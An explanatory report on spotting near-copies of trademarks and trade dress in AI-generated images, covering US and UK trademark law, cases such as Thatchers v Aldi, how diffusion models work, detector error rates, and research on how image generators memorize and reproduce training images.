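# Detecting Near-Copies of Trademarks and Trade Dress in Commercial AI-Generated Images and Designs

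## Trademarks, trade dress and image generators: the basics

Text-to-image generators are AI systems that make pictures from written prompts. Businesses use them to draft logos, packaging, product concepts and advertising. Some of these pictures contain near-copies, which resemble an existing logo, package or product look closely enough that a viewer would recognise the original or mistake one for the other. The term describes only this resemblance, so whether a business breaks the law by using a near-copy also depends on facts outside the picture, such as what the business sells and who buys it.

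Suppose a designer asks an image generator for a chilled cola in a glass bottle without naming a company. The result has no label or lettering, but most people would call it a Coke bottle because of its hourglass shape and fluted sides. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates, with images produced manually in Google's Gemini, that a Coca-Cola bottle is still recognisable by its contour, and a BMW by its "kidney" grille, when the logo is gone. The bottle is difficult for software, which has no text or emblem to find, and for lawyers, who have argued over its shape for about a century.

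### What the law protects

A trademark identifies the source of goods or services. The definition in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the official text of the US statute, covers any word, name, symbol or device that a seller uses to distinguish its goods and indicate their source, "even if that source is unknown". Buyers don't need to know the company's name, only that the goods come from a single source.

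A trademark gives narrower rights than ownership of a word or drawing would. In *What is a trademark?*, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) gives the example of a small woodworking business that cannot stop others from using a logo similar to its own on unrelated goods. US rights begin with use in trade. Registration is optional, but it extends those rights from the owner's trading area to the whole country. In the UK, a business without a registration can sue for "passing off", according to *From Pixels to Problems*, a commentary by the law firm Maucher Jenkins.

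Trade dress is a US term for the overall look of a product or its packaging, where that look identifies the source and is not functional. UK law offers similar protection through registered shapes, passing off and design rights. Trade dress originally covered only packaging, but US courts later extended it to the design of the product itself. The Supreme Court limited that extension in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Samara Brothers* (2000). Wal-Mart had sent a supplier photographs of Samara's children's clothes, and the supplier copied 16 garments with minor changes. Samara won at trial, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that the look of an unregistered product is protected only if it has "secondary meaning", meaning that buyers see the look mainly as a sign of who made the product. Even a deliberate copy made from photographs can therefore avoid infringing trade dress.

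Packaging is easier to protect than product design because people expect a package to identify its maker. They do not expect that of a product like the Court's example, a cocktail shaker shaped like a penguin. Writing for the Court, Justice Scalia gave the glass Coke bottle as a hard case, since it is packaging to someone who drinks the Coke and throws the bottle away but a product to a collector. He told courts to assume product design in unclear cases and require proof of secondary meaning.

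The Coca-Cola Company owns an EU registration for its fluted bottle, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Share a Coke*. It also applied to register the contour without fluting, arguing that this was a natural evolution of the famous bottle. The General Court of the European Union (2016), in *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Coca-Cola*, rejected the application because nothing about the plain shape set it apart from other bottles on the market. A shape can therefore remind people of a brand without being a trademark, although the company could still challenge a smooth hourglass bottle as too similar to its registered fluted one.

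Copyright, unlike trademark law, protects original expression, such as a particular drawing or photograph. In *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms*, Geddes (2024) explains that a photographer can stop others from copying the angle, lighting and composition of a picture of a dog, but not from photographing the same dog. Copyright usually doesn't protect an artist's general style. A logo can be both an artwork and a trademark, so one generated image can raise both copyright and trademark claims.

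Design law protects how a product looks, whether or not buyers connect the look with a maker. In the US, this protection is a design patent, which is available only for a new, non-obvious and ornamental design. The UK has registered designs and an automatic "design right", which protects a product's shape against direct copying, according to the business guide *Design right and registration*. A British Library leaflet describes another automatic protection, which lasts three years from publication and also covers colour, texture and surface decoration. The terms in the table come from those two guides and the USPTO's *Intellectual property basics* (2022).

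| Right | Registration | Duration | What copying means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark, trade dress | Optional, but strengthens the right | As long as use continues, with renewal of any registration | Using a sign so similar that buyers would probably be misled; the user need never have seen the original |
| Copyright | Automatic | Usually the author's life plus 70 years | Taking protected expression from the work; reaching the same result independently is allowed |
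| US design patent | Required | 15 years from grant | Making a product that looks substantially the same, even independently |
| UK registered design | Required | Up to 25 years | Making a product that gives the same overall impression, even independently |
| UK design right | Automatic | 10 years from first sale or 15 from creation, whichever ends first | Directly copying the shape |

People who use image generators can infringe a trademark without knowing it exists. According to National Law Review's *Trademark Risks in the AI Age* (2025), a company can infringe even with a logo it developed entirely on its own. The main test for infringement is confusion. Owners of famous marks can also sue for dilution, which is harm to a mark's distinctiveness or reputation, even if no one is confused.

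A design patent expires, but the public can associate a product's shape with its source indefinitely. Gersen and Hemphill's *The Coca-Cola Bottle* describes how Coca-Cola wanted a bottle that people could identify by touch in the dark, and first protected it with design patents. The first patent covered a bulging prototype, not the slimmer bottle that went into production in 1916, so rivals were probably free to copy the real one, though few seem to have noticed. Three successive patents nominally covered about 36 years, and by then the public had come to treat the shape as a sign of source.

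### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a developer adds varying amounts of random noise to a very large set of captioned images and adjusts a neural network until it can estimate the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To generate an image, the program first converts the prompt into numbers with a text encoder, then starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates how much of the current image is noise, and the program removes part of it. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, a Sony AI report, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) ran three freely downloadable models this way with 50 steps per image.

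At each step the network commonly makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without. The program then exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The number *w* is the guidance scale, which Hoag and colleagues set at 7.5. A higher value pushes the picture harder towards what those words were paired with in the training images. If most training images captioned as cola in glass bottles showed one company's bottle, the estimates will lean towards that bottle's shape, even if the prompt doesn't name the company. In some cases the model goes further and reproduces particular training content, which is called memorization. Some newer systems build the image piece by piece, as a chatbot builds a sentence, but they too draw on associations learned in training, and neither process includes a check against a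 trademark register.

### How software compares and recognises images

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents an image. A neural network produces the list and is trained to give similar images similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists divided by the product of their magnitudes. A list's magnitude is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each magnitude is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1.

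Malarz and colleagues used embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, to check that a picture still showed the same scene after they had removed the branding. These embeddings suit this check because they capture the subject and layout of the whole image, so photographs of two rival colas on the same beach may score as more similar than photographs of one company's logo on a can and on a lorry.

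A vision-language model (VLM) can answer written questions about an image. Hoag and colleagues asked one whether an image contained any character, celebrity or commercial logo, which one, and where. They withheld the prompt used to generate the image so that it could not bias the answer. They told the VLM to count partial, stylised and altered depictions, but to answer "no" if the image was too generic to tie to a single name. Malarz and colleagues had their VLM choose from twelve brands or "no brand", and told it to consider silhouette and materials as well as logos. A fixed list makes scoring easy but prevents the VLM from identifying any other brand.

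### From the model to the shop shelf

Several parties are involved in producing and selling the cola bottle. The model provider trains the generator or offers it to others. A deployer builds it into a product, such as an app for designing drinks packaging. The downstream designer, who may be a freelancer or the drinks company itself, picks an image and uses it commercially. Then a printer or bottle maker produces the packaging, and a shop sells the product.

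The provider can check first, by removing duplicate images from the training data, refusing certain prompts, or inspecting each picture before returning it. A deployer can add its own prompt and image checks, and it knows that its customers are designing drinks packaging, which the provider may not. The designer can search trademark and design registers and ask a lawyer, a process called clearance. The legal answer depends on the name, the goods and the country of sale, which no one knows before this stage.

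The early checks can also be missing. None of the three downloadable models that Hoag and colleagues ran on their own machines refused a prompt, so a designer who works that way starts with no filter. Users of commercial tools are unlikely to get a warning either, as Maucher Jenkins' lawyers observed in 2025 that most AI platforms do not alert users when an output resembles an existing trademark.

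After that, finding copies is left to chance. Samara learned of the Wal-Mart copies because a buyer for another chain, JCPenney, saw what she took for Samara's clothes on Wal-Mart's racks and called to complain about the price. By then the copies had already been designed, manufactured and distributed.

### Recognisable, similar, infringing

People often confuse three questions about such a bottle: whether a brand is recognisable in it, whether it is similar to a particular mark, and whether using it infringes.

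Recognition depends on the viewer, since one person or VLM may associate a picture with a name and another may not. Most tests of image generators measure recognition, and Hoag and colleagues state that their detector's verdict is not a legal conclusion.

Similarity is judged by comparing the output with one specific sign, such as the fluted bottle in the EU register. An output can closely match an obscure mark that no viewer would recognise. For example, a generator might produce a logo almost identical to that of a regional brewery. A detector built around global brands will miss it, but the brewery may still have a good claim if the new logo is used on beer.

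Trademark infringement requires use in trade and usually a likelihood that the relevant buyers would be confused. According to Maucher Jenkins, generating a brand-like image does not automatically infringe, and the legal risk arises when a business puts a confusingly similar sign on packaging, a website or promotional material. Whether a provider itself "uses" a mark by returning such an image is a separate dispute. The same logo may be harmless on furniture and unlawful on beer, but a detector would give the same result for both because the pixels are identical.

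### Counting a detector's mistakes

Detectors assess only whether people would recognize a brand in an image, so their error rates measure mistakes about recognition. For example, if people judge 20 of 100 generated images to be branded, a detector might correctly flag 16 of those 20 and wrongly flag 16 others.

- Precision is the share of flagged images that are truly branded: 16 of 32, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of truly branded images that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
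- The false-positive rate is the share of brand-free images that it wrongly flags: 16 of 80, or 20%.

That last figure is realistic. Malarz and colleagues tested the VLM they chose as their judge on 1,200 generated images with no brand in them, and it wrongly identified a brand in about 21% of them.

Precision also depends on how common branded images are. If the same detector checks 100 images of which only 5 are branded, it catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 19 of the other 95, so precision drops to 4 in 23, about 17%. A packaging studio that rarely gets a branded output would spend most of its checking time on false alarms, even though the detector looked passable on the first batch.

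## When a resemblance infringes

American and European courts apply different tests to near-copies, so the same packaging can be lawful in one place and unlawful in the other. US disputes mostly depend on whether buyers would probably be mistaken about who made or endorsed the goods. UK and EU courts apply that test too, but there the owner of a well-known mark can also win when nobody is mistaken, as happened in a 2025 English case over a can of lemon cider.

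### The US confusion test

Each federal appeals court has its own list of factors for deciding whether confusion is likely. The best known are the *Polaroid* list, from the Second Circuit in New York, and the *Sleekcraft* list, from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Each is named after the case that set it out, and the two overlap heavily. The table gives the eight *Sleekcraft* factors, as listed in Amazon Sellers Lawyer's *Multi Time Machine v. Amazon.com*, and what a picture alone can show about each.

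| Factor | What a court considers | Visible in the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the marks | How alike they are in look, sound and meaning | Look, yes; sound and meaning only in part |
| Strength of the mark | How distinctive it is, and how well buyers know it | Partly |
| Relatedness of the goods | Whether buyers might expect one company to sell both | Only if the picture shows the product |
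| Marketing channels | Where each company sells and advertises | No |
| Buyer care | How closely buyers look before paying | No, though the type of product gives a hint |
| Actual confusion | Whether real buyers have made the mistake | No |
| Intent | Whether the seller set out to imitate | Rarely |
| Likely expansion | Whether the owner may soon enter the seller's market | No |

Image software is best at measuring visual similarity, but courts also compare meaning. In *Qualitex v. Jacobson Products* (1995), a Supreme Court case about a colour, Justice Breyer listed pairs of names that judges have had to compare, including "Cyclone" and "Tornado" for wire fences. Logos based on those two names could share a meaning but no visible feature. Colour poses a different problem. The defendant objected that a shade changes with the light, and Breyer replied that a court can recreate the lighting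 in which the product is normally sold. The lighting in a generated mock-up is invented, so its colours may not match those of the printed box.

A mark's strength has two parts, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions. The first is how distinctive the mark is in itself. Judges place words on a scale that starts with generic terms, which nobody can own, and runs through descriptive words ("Tasty" for bread) and suggestive ones ("Tide" for detergent) to arbitrary or invented names ("Camel" for cigarettes, "Kodak" for film). The second is how well the market knows the mark. An image generator readily reproducing a brand is loose evidence of fame, but a mark can be strong among electricians and still rarely appear in the pictures used to train these models.

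Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instructions, confusion is more likely if there is a strong possibility that the trademark owner will expand into the other company's market, even if their goods differ. Judges can disagree on how this applies, as they did when the grocery chain Trader Joe's sued its employees' union over merchandise on the union's website. According to IP Update's *Solidarity*, the trial court thought confusion unlikely because the chain doesn't sell many of those items, such as buttons and mugs, and the site plainly belonged to a union critical of the company. The Ninth Circuit disagreed after reading the allegations in the light most favourable to Trader Joe's.

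The context in which a mark appears can matter as much as the mark itself. Multi Time Machine, a maker of military-style watches, sued Amazon because a search for its watches brought up other brands. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Amazon in its final opinion, which Justia summarises. It held that no reasonably prudent online shopper was likely to be confused, because Amazon had labelled each watch with its name and manufacturer and included photographs. One judge dissented, arguing that a jury should consider "initial interest confusion", in which a resemblance attracts shoppers who realise the truth before they buy. The court had itself sent the case to a jury in July 2015, applying the same factors to the same facts, but it later replaced that opinion.

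Evidence that buyers have already been confused is persuasive, but a trademark owner can win without it, as the Ninth Circuit repeated in a 2016 decision reproduced on FindLaw. There is no such evidence for or against a design that has never been on sale. Evidence of intent is also found outside the image, in emails, design briefs and earlier drafts. Courts don't add the factors up as a score, and they can consider others, so even if software assessed all eight, someone would still have to make a judgement.

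### Three levels of protection in the UK and EU

Lord Justice Arnold describes the structure of UK trade mark law in the Court of Appeal's *Thatchers Cider Company Limited v Aldi Stores Limited* (2025). The Trade Marks Act 1994 implemented an EU directive, and Brexit left most of the Act's provisions unchanged, so UK and EU trade mark law still share the same structure.

An identical sign on identical goods infringes without proof of confusion. If the sign or the goods are only similar, the owner must show that buyers are likely to be confused, which includes wrongly believing that the two businesses are connected. Marks with a reputation get the strongest protection, because their owners can object to a similar sign on any goods, even if no one is confused, provided that the sign takes unfair advantage of the mark or harms it.

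The reputation claim, under section 10(3) of the Act, has nine conditions:

1. The mark has a reputation in the UK.
2. Someone else uses a sign within the UK.
3. The use is in the course of trade.
4. The owner has not consented.
5. The sign is identical or similar to the mark.
6. The use relates to goods or services.
7. The sign creates a "link" with the mark in the mind of the average consumer.
8. The use causes one of three injuries: unfair advantage, harm to the mark's distinctive character, or harm to its reputation.
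9. The user has no "due cause", meaning no good enough reason.

The average consumer is an imaginary buyer of the goods in question, reasonably well informed and observant. A link exists if the sign calls the mark to that buyer's mind. This condition isn't in the Act. The EU's Court of Justice added it to connect the sign with the injury. Recognition tests of image generators measure something close to this link, but it is only one of nine conditions. The second and third also raise the question of whether a model provider "uses" a sign by generating it, which an English court considered in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

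The leading case on unfair advantage is *L'Oréal v Bellure*, about cheap imitations of perfumes such as Trésor. Some came in similar bottles and boxes, though these were unlikely to mislead anyone. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that a seller takes unfair advantage by riding "on the coat-tails" of a mark to benefit from its attraction and prestige, without paying for the marketing that created them. The owner need not show confusion or harm to the mark. Lord Justice Jacob, who had to apply the ruling in England, complained that it made the word "unfair" meaningless. Arnold disagrees, because the Court of Appeal has since accepted, in a dispute between two companies called Argos, that a seller can benefit from another's mark without doing so unfairly.

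In *Jack Wills v House of Fraser* (2014), Arnold had already concluded that a court can find unfair advantage from the effect of a sign, even if the owner can't prove that the seller intended to take advantage. This matters for anyone whose generator produces a resemblance nobody asked for. Aldi did not challenge Arnold's conclusion in the cider case.

### Dilution

Dilution covers the other two injuries. Harm to distinctiveness, often called blurring, occurs when a mark becomes less able to identify a single source. Harm to reputation, or tarnishment, occurs when the other seller's goods make the mark less attractive. Another seller's use of a luxury brand's pattern on bin bags might cause both.

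US federal law limits dilution claims to marks that the general public widely recognises nationwide. A mark famous only among cider drinkers would not qualify. The statute also does not list free-riding as a type of dilution, so an owner who can show only that a rival gained from the resemblance has a much weaker case in the US than in Britain.

### When packaging and product shapes qualify

The owner of an unregistered trade dress in the US must prove that it is distinctive and not functional, and that the rival's version is likely to confuse buyers. Whether an artist's style can meet these requirements is less settled.

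A look can be "inherently distinctive", meaning buyers would take it as a sign of source from the start, or it can become distinctive by acquiring secondary meaning over time. In *Two Pesos v. Taco Cabana* (1992), the Supreme Court considered the look of Taco Cabana, a Texas chain of Mexican restaurants that had patios with murals, bright awnings and neon stripes. Two Pesos opened in Houston with a very similar look before Taco Cabana arrived there. The jury found that Taco Cabana's look was inherently distinctive but had no secondary meaning in Texas, and the Supreme Court held that inherent distinctiveness was enough for protection.

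Justice White gave two main reasons. The statute contains no basis for treating a distinctive look differently from a distinctive word. Requiring secondary meaning from the outset could also let a competitor take a small company's look before the company had time to expand.

Eight years later, in *Wal-Mart v. Samara*, a case about children's clothing, the Court kept the *Two Pesos* rule for packaging but required secondary meaning for product design. Besides considering buyers' expectations, Justice Scalia worried that lawsuits would harm competition, because the threat of a plausible claim, even one that would fail, could deter a company from selling a similar product. He had little confidence that anyone could write a clear test for inherently distinctive designs, and noted that the government's lawyer could not say whether Samara's clothes would pass the government's proposed test. Designers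 could also protect a new look with a design patent or copyright before it acquired secondary meaning, as Samara had done for parts of its designs.

Scalia accounted for *Two Pesos* less neatly, writing that a restaurant's décor was either packaging or some third thing "akin to" it. Still, the distinction between packaging and product design matters for generated images. A generated carton that closely resembles a new rival's unusual one may infringe from the rival's first day of trading, while an equally close copy of a lamp may not infringe until the public associates the lamp's design with its maker.

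Colour follows the same rule as product design. Qualitex had made green-gold pads for dry-cleaning presses since the 1950s when a rival began selling pads in a similar shade. The Supreme Court held that a single colour can be a trademark, but only with secondary meaning. Justice Breyer gave the example of orange jam, whose colour doesn't immediately signal a brand the way an invented name on the label does.

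Qualitex also had to satisfy the functionality rule, which prevents anyone from owning a useful feature as a trademark. The rule exists because patents give inventors a limited monopoly, while trademarks can last forever. Breyer gave the example of a light bulb whose shape gives more light. Once the patent expired, rivals could copy the shape even if everyone associated it with one maker. A feature can also be useful because of how it looks. Courts have barred a company from owning black for outboard motors, because black makes a motor look smaller and goes with boats of many colours. Green-gold had no such advantage on a press pad, since other colours would hide stains equally well.

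In *TrafFix Devices v. Marketing Displays* (2001), the Court applied the rule against protecting functional features to a road sign stand with two visible springs that kept it upright in strong wind. The patents on the spring design had expired, and TrafFix had sent one of the stands abroad to be copied, but it still won on the trade dress claim. A feature is functional if it is essential to the product's use or purpose, or if it affects cost or quality. An expired patent that claims the feature is strong evidence that it is functional. A lower court had suggested that TrafFix could use three springs or hide the two behind a cover. Justice Kennedy rejected that because competitors need not look for alternatives to a functional feature. A decorative pattern painted on the springs might have been protectable.

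TrafFix nevertheless lost on the name, because it had called its product WindBuster and the original was WindMaster. A product can therefore have an infringing name even if anyone may copy its shape.

Later courts have read functionality broadly. In *Ezaki Gliko Kabushiki Kaisha v. Lotte International America Co* (Hall Approved), the Third Circuit held that a feature is functional if it is useful, and that copying is usually legal. Ezaki Glico, which makes the chocolate-coated biscuit sticks called Pocky, lost to its rival Lotte, even though a detector would correctly find the two companies' biscuits very similar.

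### Thatchers v Aldi

Thatchers, a cider maker, launched a cloudy lemon cider in February 2020 and registered the label design as a trademark that May. It spent more than £2.9 million promoting the drink over two years. In May 2022 Aldi, a discount supermarket, launched its own lemon cider under its Taurus brand.

Aldi had used the Thatchers drink as its "benchmark", the product whose quality it aimed to match, and the Thatchers can as a reference for the packaging. After seeing a first design in the usual Taurus style, an Aldi employee emailed the design agency to ask for "a hybrid of Taurus and Thatcher's", more playful and with lemons added. Someone could type almost the same request into an image generator.

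The table follows the trial judge's comparison of the two designs, with the horizontal lines that the appeal judges later gave more weight.

| Element | Thatchers' registered label | Aldi's can | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | "Thatchers" in the centre | "Taurus" under a bull's head | Dissimilar |
| Product name | Large, decorative lettering in the centre | Small, plain lettering lower down | Same words, but they only describe the drink |
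| Fruit | Whole lemons with large green leaves | Whole lemons with smaller, separate leaves | Similar idea, different treatment |
| Background | Creamy yellow | Creamy yellow | Similar |
| Curved "swoosh" | None | Yellow, green and gold | Dissimilar |
| Arched wording | Yes | No | Dissimilar |
| Horizontal lines | Faint | Faint | Similar, but buyers would not notice them |

Thatchers lost at trial in 2024. NIPC Law's *Trade Marks and Passing off* (2024) explains that the judge first identified the average consumer as a shopper buying alcoholic drinks. She then found the similarity low and rejected the confusion claim, and Thatchers did not appeal on that point. She also rejected the reputation claim, though she accepted that Aldi's can would remind shoppers of Thatchers. She thought Aldi had tried to keep a safe distance and that lemons on a lemon drink were commonplace.

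The Court of Appeal reversed her decision on the reputation claim in January 2025. It found that she had confused an intention to deceive with an intention to benefit from someone else's reputation. Aldi's witness had said that he wanted shoppers to recognise the cider as Taurus, which answered the first accusation but not the second. She had also counted the round shape of Aldi's can as a difference from the flat registered label, although Thatchers printed its label on cans too.

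The faint lines became important at this stage, though the trial judge had rightly ignored them when considering confusion because shoppers wouldn't notice them. Arnold observed that copying often shows in inessential details, and nobody had offered another explanation for the lines. The lines, the email and the departure from the usual Taurus look, which had no fruit on it, led him to conclude that Aldi wanted to tell shoppers its cider was like Thatchers, only cheaper.

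Shoppers noticed the resemblance. One wrote online that Aldi's cider fell a little short of the Thatchers drink but was hard to fault at half the price. Aldi sold about £1.66 million of the cider by the end of 2022, and there was no evidence that it had spent anything on promotion. The court inferred that the resemblance had helped sales, and that this was unfair because Thatchers had paid to build the reputation.

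The inference about sales is the weakest part of the reasoning. Arnold accepted that the sales data were limited and made comparisons difficult. He relied partly on Aldi's not having tried to show that it would have sold as much with its usual design. This approach makes it hard for a seller to defend itself once a court has found that it meant to remind people of a rival.

Aldi mainly objected that only the word "Thatchers" was distinctive, and that Thatchers was claiming lemons and a yellow background for itself. The court answered that Thatchers had registered the whole label, which had its own reputation. Other lemon drinks also showed lemons without looking so much like Thatchers'. Aldi also argued that it had only used descriptive elements, which the Act permits if the use follows honest commercial practices. Arnold refused to split the design into parts for that defence. In any case,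 he found the use unfair, and said that if Aldi did not know about the trademark, it would have been reasonable to search for it.

Thatchers also argued, unsuccessfully, that Aldi's cider damaged its reputation because the can said "made with premium fruit" although the drink contained no real lemon juice. The court agreed that the wording was misleading but found no evidence that anyone thought less of Thatchers as a result.

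Aldi asked for permission to appeal, arguing that the judges had created a new wrong of "mere copying". The UK Supreme Court refused the application on 4 June 2025 because it raised no arguable point of law, according to the court's *Thatchers Cider Company Limited (Respondent) v Aldi Stores Limited (Appellant)* (2025). An intellectual property lawyer quoted in Food Manufacture's *Aldi v Thatchers* (2025) called it one of the most important brand protection decisions in years. By then Aldi's lemon cider, a seasonal product, had sold out within ten months of its launch.

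### What a detector would need to know

A detector that looked only at the two cans might have reported a shared colour scheme, lemons on both and different brand names. To assess infringement, it would also need the trademark register, including the exact design each owner has registered, for which goods and in which country. Thatchers pointed out at the appeal that other Taurus ciders closely resembled those of Strongbow, the UK's leading cider brand. Thatchers accepted that Strongbow would have no reputation claim unless it had registered the features that Aldi imitated. Image software could score the Strongbow and Thatchers resemblances equally, although the law might treat them differently.

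The detector would also need the mark owner's sales and advertising records to show a reputation, surveys or similar evidence to show secondary meaning, and old patents to show whether a feature is functional. Some of this is public, but software can look up little of it by image.

The user would have to tell the software what the product is, where and to whom it will be sold, and what else will be on the label. A record of the prompts, reference pictures and rejected drafts would help to show intent, as Aldi's emails did. Reporting small matching details separately from overall similarity would also be useful, because the faint lines on the cider can helped to prove copying but would barely affect an averaged score.

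Some of the evidence doesn't exist yet when a designer chooses an image. The online comments and sales figures that counted against Aldi came only after the cans were in the shops.

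## How models come to reproduce marks

An image generator has only what it learned in training and whatever the user supplies, whereas Aldi's design agency had a Thatchers can to work from. The generator can produce a near-copy in three ways. It may copy all or part of a particular training image. It may have learned the mark as a concept, the way it learned what a bicycle looks like, and so be able to draw it in scenes that were never photographed. Or it may draw something simple, such as a leaf in a circle, that resembles an existing mark by chance.

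Most of the research concerns the copying of training images, because it grew out of worries about privacy and copyright. Models probably reproduce trademarks more often through learned concepts, since someone who asks for a product shot usually gets a new picture that contains an existing logo.

### Why a logo is easy to learn

During training, the network estimates the noise in an image and is penalised by the square of its error, so when several pictures could lie beneath the noise, it does best by aiming for their average. For example, if the caption is "cola can on a table" and the image is almost pure noise, the table could be oak or glass and the light could come from either side, so the average table is a blur. The can's logo looks nearly the same in every photograph, apart from its size and angle, so averaging blurs it much less. Learning the logo also reduces the error on thousands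 of images, while learning the grain of one table reduces it on only one.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a similar contrast in Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator released in 2022. When Webster stopped the model after one denoising step, ordinary prompts gave a blur, but prompts tied to memorized images gave a picture with clear edges. Repetition also explains why Stable Diffusion sometimes drew Getty Images' watermark, which later became an issue in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

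### Copying whole training images

Two studies, published in December 2022 and January 2023, showed that Stable Diffusion can reproduce pictures from its training data. Researchers could check this because the training images came from LAION, a public collection of billions of web images and their captions.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, worked from a strict definition. A training image *x* is extractable if an efficient program that never receives *x* can get the model to produce an image *x̂* such that

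ℓ(*x*, *x̂*) ≤ δ

Here ℓ is a measure of distance, and δ is the largest distance that still counts as a copy. For Stable Diffusion they used the root-mean-square difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

ℓ(*a*, *b*) = √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² / *d*)

where *d* is the number of values in each image. They set δ at 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG shifts it by about 0.02.

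This definition leaves out many recognisable images. When prompted for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced an entirely recognisable image of him, but it did not count because even the closest training images were more than 0.3 away. A recognisable Coke bottle on a new table would probably not count either.

The search had four steps:

1. Find the training images with the most near-duplicates, using CLIP embeddings, and take the captions of the top 350,000.
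2. Generate 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all.
3. Look for at least 10 near-identical images among each 500. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so a cluster like this suggests memorization.
4. Compare the strongest candidates with the training images.

The search found 94 images that met the definition, and checking the top candidates by eye brought the total to 109. The researchers then ran the same search on Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public, using only the 1,000 most duplicated captions. They found 23 memorized images, or 2.3% of captions, compared with about 0.03% for Stable Diffusion, and concluded that memorization depends heavily on a model's size and training. Part of the gap may come from the test, since the 1,000 most duplicated captions are more likely to produce copies than the top 350,000. Imagen also reproduced 3 of the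 500 most unusual images in its training data, each of which appeared there only once, so copying doesn't require heavy repetition, although repetition makes it more likely.

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition of replication that suits logos. An output replicates training content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes such as flipping. The researchers generated an image from each of 9,000 random training captions, then found its closest match in the training data by comparing embeddings from SSCD, a network trained to recognise copied images. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying in that group.

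The 1.88% figure could understate or overstate how often models copy images in ordinary use. The researchers searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so they missed copies of anything outside that set. But their prompts were real training captions, which can contain phrases closely tied to particular images, and most users type something else.

Models copy whole images less often as the training set grows. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small diffusion models on sets of different sizes and drew 500 samples from each. With 100 training images, 483 of the samples were copies, and with 2,000 or more, none were. A famous logo's share of the training set doesn't shrink in the same way, because a larger set also contains more pictures of that logo.

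### Copying part of an image

Somepalli and colleagues noticed that adding the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time. The phrase reads like a shop listing, and shops often reuse one photograph of a room while changing the picture on the wall.

Webster called this kind of result a "template verbatim". The model reproduces a training image except in a region that varied during training, such as the carpet in a furniture advertisement. The first version of Stable Diffusion yielded 71 exact copies and 45 templates. The second version, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data, yielded 4 exact copies and 21 templates. A search for duplicates can miss pictures that differ in one region. Webster also got 8 templates from version 4 of Midjourney, a commercial generator, after trying about 100 prompts by hand.

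Those prompts came from training captions. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) showed that plain product descriptions can be enough. The researchers collected 108 phrases such as "area rug" and "unisex T-shirt" from online shops and added a simple pattern or colour to each. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43 of the phrases reproduced at least one shop template, and 67 templates were identified in all. The prompt "Blue Unisex T-Shirt" generated the face of a real person. A designer making a mock-up could easily type a similar prompt.

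The researchers also tested 35 short prompts that real users had typed, and 15 produced template copies. They had picked prompts containing phrases from their own list, so ordinary prompts might not produce copies at the same rate.

The table compares the searches. Each group chose prompts meant to find copies, and the groups counted copies differently, so the totals don't show which model copies most.

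| Search | Prompts | Images per prompt | Copies | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | 350,000 captions of much-duplicated images | 500 | 109 | Near-identical whole images |
| Nasr and colleagues, Imagen | 1,000 captions of much-duplicated images | 500 | 23 | Near-identical whole images |
| Somepalli and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | 9,000 random captions | 1 | About 170 | Similarity score above 0.5 |
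| Webster, Stable Diffusion | 30,000 preselected captions | 500 | 153 | Whole images and templates |
| Yarkoni and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | 108 product phrases | About 100 | 67 | Templates |

Yarkoni and colleagues also found copying, though less of it, in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1. The prompt "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt", which had produced nearly exact copies in an older model, still produced close resemblances in Midjourney v6.1. The researchers reused prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they may have missed ones that work better on the newer models. All three models date from 2024, and generators have changed considerably since.

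Some outputs mixed several sources, with a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. A generated package could combine one brand's badge with another's bottle in the same way.

### Why whole-image scores miss a copied logo

Suppose a generated picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains a perfect copy of a logo 100 pixels square, which covers about 4% of the picture. If the rest differs from the training photograph by 0.3 on Nasr and colleagues' measure, the distance for the whole picture is 0.3 × √0.96, or about 0.29. The perfect copy barely lowers the score, which is still nearly twice the limit of 0.15.

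Embeddings can have the same weakness for a different reason. If a generated image combines a can from one photograph with a car from an unrelated one, a score that detects both copies must place the generated image close to both photographs. Two photographs close to the same image can't be far from each other, so the score would also have to treat the unrelated photographs as similar. Somepalli and colleagues avoided this by splitting each embedding into chunks, comparing the chunks separately and keeping the best match.

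*Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much partial copying a standard detector misses. The detector uses the difference between the model's noise estimates with and without the prompt, which is unusually large for memorized images. It was set to wrongly flag 1% of non-memorized images. When it averaged the difference over 50 denoising steps, it caught every wholly copied image but only 56% of the partly copied ones. When it averaged over 10 steps, it caught 95% of the partial copies, so the shortfall depends largely on how the detector is set up.

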